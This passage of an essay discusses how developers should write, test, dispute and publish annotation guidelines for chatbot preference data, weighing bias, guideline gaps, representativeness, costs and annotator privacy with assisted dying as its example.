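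### The case for a written standard

A company that answers questions about assisted dying for millions of people has good reason to want consistent answers. Röttger and colleagues showed with hate speech that detailed guidelines can make annotators apply one standard. Outsiders can't easily challenge the private standards of 40 annotators, but the researchers argue that written guidelines make the standard visible, so outsiders can review and challenge it.

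Guidelines can also reduce prejudice in the labels. Röttger and colleagues cite research by Maarten Sap and others in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. An instruction to take dialect into account could partly protect speakers from this bias. In related research, targeted instructions reduced racial bias but didn't eliminate it.

Coyne's argument from responsibility also favours written standards. A developer that openly asks annotators to apply its own judgment remains responsible for the results. If it instead selects annotators who agree with its staff and then claims to have consulted the public, it appears to share responsibility for harmful answers while keeping control of them.

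### Who writes it, and what it leaves out

Critics object that a few guideline writers decide for everyone, and these writers can influence the data even without meaning to. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found that 36% of the worked examples for one reading-comprehension dataset began with some version of "What is the name", as did 59% of the questions that crowdworkers then wrote. In a further comparison on two datasets, the most common pattern in the examples was much rarer when crowdworkers wrote questions without seeing them. Annotators who only choose between responses have less opportunity to copy wording, so the effect on preference data may be smaller.

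Removing the guidelines, however, would leave the decision to the annotators, who are also a small group that the public didn't choose. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey, nearly 90% had a degree, 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and none was 65 or older. A group with no older people is a particularly odd choice to represent the public on assisted dying. Unguided annotators' standards are also harder to inspect than a written rule.

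In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt propose that a panel of people of different ages, religions, nationalities and levels of education should write the guidelines. They would use the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to set moral limits, though they admit that its interpretation is controversial. Somebody would still have to choose the panel, and its members may not have equal influence in discussion, but outsiders could at least see who had written the guidelines.

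The objection about gaps is harder to answer. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that somebody has to decide what a general principle requires in each case, because the principle itself can't. For example, "Don't take sides" leaves open whether a chatbot may say "assisted suicide", as Christian Today does, or "medical aid in dying", as New York's law does. An annotator decides by choosing a response, and the dataset doesn't record that the principle left the choice open.

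Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. In Anthropic's harmlessness data and the Peking University dataset, at least two of the 21 principles favoured different responses in 15% to 20% of pairs. Even when the principles didn't conflict, human labels contradicted them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14% to 20% in the Peking University data. The researchers call these labels arbitrary. That is too harsh, because the principles came from a separate project and the annotators weren't trying to apply them. The results also depend on GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles. On Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted that interpretation in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%, while GPT-4o contradicted its own interpretation in under 1%.

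Longer guidelines help only up to a point. Buyl and colleagues observe that adding principles leaves fewer pairs undecided but is likely to create more conflicts, and that making principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs uncovered. Razeghi recommends that annotators, like judges writing opinions, record why they put one principle ahead of another, which would expose gaps in the guidelines.

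A pilot can find some gaps in the guidelines cheaply. In the pilot for *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), people labelled about 50 items, and the researchers answered their questions and revised the guidelines before the main work began. Five people labelling 50 items would cost $250 at a dollar a label. The paper keeps the remaining disagreement, arguing that it didn't come from unclear guidelines because the five annotators gave five different labels only about 1% of the time. That is weak evidence, because a vague rule with two plausible readings would split five people into two groups, and they would almost never give five different labels.

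The last objection is that a single standard records dissent as error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, so it couldn't all be noise. Defenders of prescriptive annotation can reply that a label may be wrong under the policy even if the annotator's opinion is reasonable. That is true, but a dataset that stores only the corrected label doesn't preserve the opinion or show that the guideline was in doubt. Asking annotators a second question, "Do you agree with the policy here?", would record both and take only a few more seconds.

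### Separate tasks and separate pay

Coyne mainly proposes separating the tasks, with different recruits, instructions and checks for each. The evidence is encouraging but incomplete. In *Safe RLHF*, annotators agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall preference, and Coyne cites a 2024 study by Hamish Ivison and others in which ratings of separate qualities outperformed overall ratings. But neither result tests his full proposal, and agreement and performance can improve without the labels becoming more representative.

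Representativeness is the expensive part. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. One study they cite collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 items. At a dollar a label, one overall judgment on each of 10,000 pairs costs $10,000, and 100 on each cost $1 million. For about $40,000, the developer could ask one person about the policy and one about the facts for every pair, and ask 100 people about fairness for only the 200 most contested pairs. Careful fact-checking would raise the total.

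It may be cheaper to ask the public about rules instead of responses. A developer could pay 1,000 randomly selected people $20 each to consider whether a chatbot should ever take a side on assisted dying, then train ordinary annotators to apply the answer. The margin of error for a sample that size is about three percentage points. The public would decide the rule, and annotators would apply the public's judgment instead of the designers'. Coyne describes a similar division of labour in Collective Constitutional AI, where an outside group chooses the principles and an AI model applies them. Asking the public would make the rule more legitimate, but the rule would still have gaps.

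González Barman and colleagues suggest judging the fairness of individual answers by collecting distinct viewpoints instead of asking every annotator to be neutral. Supporters and opponents of assisted dying could each judge whether a response states their case as they would. Response B would probably fail with opponents. Partisans might mark every answer down to pull the chatbot towards their side, so the developer should include some answers written by respected advocates of each view and check whether those pass.

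However the developer collects the labels, it still has to decide how much weight to give a wrong date relative to taking sides. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests that the same choice between extension, evidence and authority applies to setting these weights.

A related proposal is to penalise annotators only where someone can verify the answer. Shaw and colleagues' experiment offers some support, since penalties for disagreement improved accuracy on questions with correct answers, though a penalty for wrong answers had less effect. Verified answers also need updating. In July 2026, Christian Today reported that the Isle of Man's assisted dying bill was still waiting for Royal Assent. By October, Dignity in Dying's *Assisted dying legalised in Isle of Man* described the island as the second Crown Dependency to legalise the practice. A gold question written in July could therefore penalise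 an annotator who gave the up-to-date answer in October.

If the developer doesn't penalize answers to value questions, it loses a way to discourage careless work. It can still repeat some items or ask what a response was about, and exclude annotators who plainly aren't reading. It should also put fact-checking and value questions in separate sessions, because annotators who get a bonus for checking facts but flat pay for judging fairness have a reason to hurry through the fairness questions.

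### Disputing and publishing the guidelines

Annotators are often the first to notice problems with guidelines, but they may not know enough to explain what is wrong. An interviewee in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reported that annotators often say they could do better work if they knew what the data were for. Another said that instructions were incomplete or altered by the time they reached annotators. These projects involved data for perception systems, but long chains of vendors are common in chatbot work too.

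A project can set a strict standard and still give annotators a way to dispute it. In a project on Chinese court judgments, the *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) forbid annotators to introduce their own rules. But annotators record their reasons when they resolve a routine disagreement, and the project lead or an expert decides disputes about core concepts and adds them to a file of difficult issues.

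*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, gives a rough idea of the workload. A senior researcher had to decide 152 of its 3,600 items (4.2%) because all three annotators had chosen different labels. If annotators disputed the guidelines equally often, 10,000 comparisons would produce about 420 disputes. If each dispute took five minutes of an annotator's time at $20 an hour and ten minutes of an expert's at $60 an hour, the total cost would be about $4,900. That would add about half to the cost of labels at $1 each, but only 5% at $10 each. Each ruling can also settle many similar cases.

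The developer should pay for the time spent on a dispute whether or not the annotator wins. If it pays only for successful disputes, annotators will raise the ones they expect the expert to uphold, and will again be guessing what the developer thinks. A weekly limit would discourage people from raising disputes just for the money. The strongest argument for the proposal is that it removes a known reason to keep quiet. No one has tested whether it would improve chatbot data.

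Publishing guidelines takes little work, since the documents already exist. González Barman and colleagues could discuss what OpenAI counted as harmful because it had published its InstructGPT instructions. In them, OpenAI classified a sentence saying that Stalin had good reason to think his enemies were plotting against him as potentially harmful. Because the example is public, readers can dispute it. By contrast, Röttger and colleagues note that Facebook's 300 pages of moderation guidelines became public in 2021 through a whistleblower. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some material, such as the answers to gold questions and instructions that would help people get around safety rules.

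Individual labels are more sensitive. Publishing them would let outsiders check whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted, but an annotator's answers about assisted dying may reveal her religion or her experience of illness. Replacing names with codes may not hide her identity if the file also gives her age, nationality and education. Developers could publish the number of votes for each response and let approved researchers study the individual records under a confidentiality agreement. That would take staff time and limit who could check the data, but it would preserve the record of disagreement while protecting annotators' privacy.
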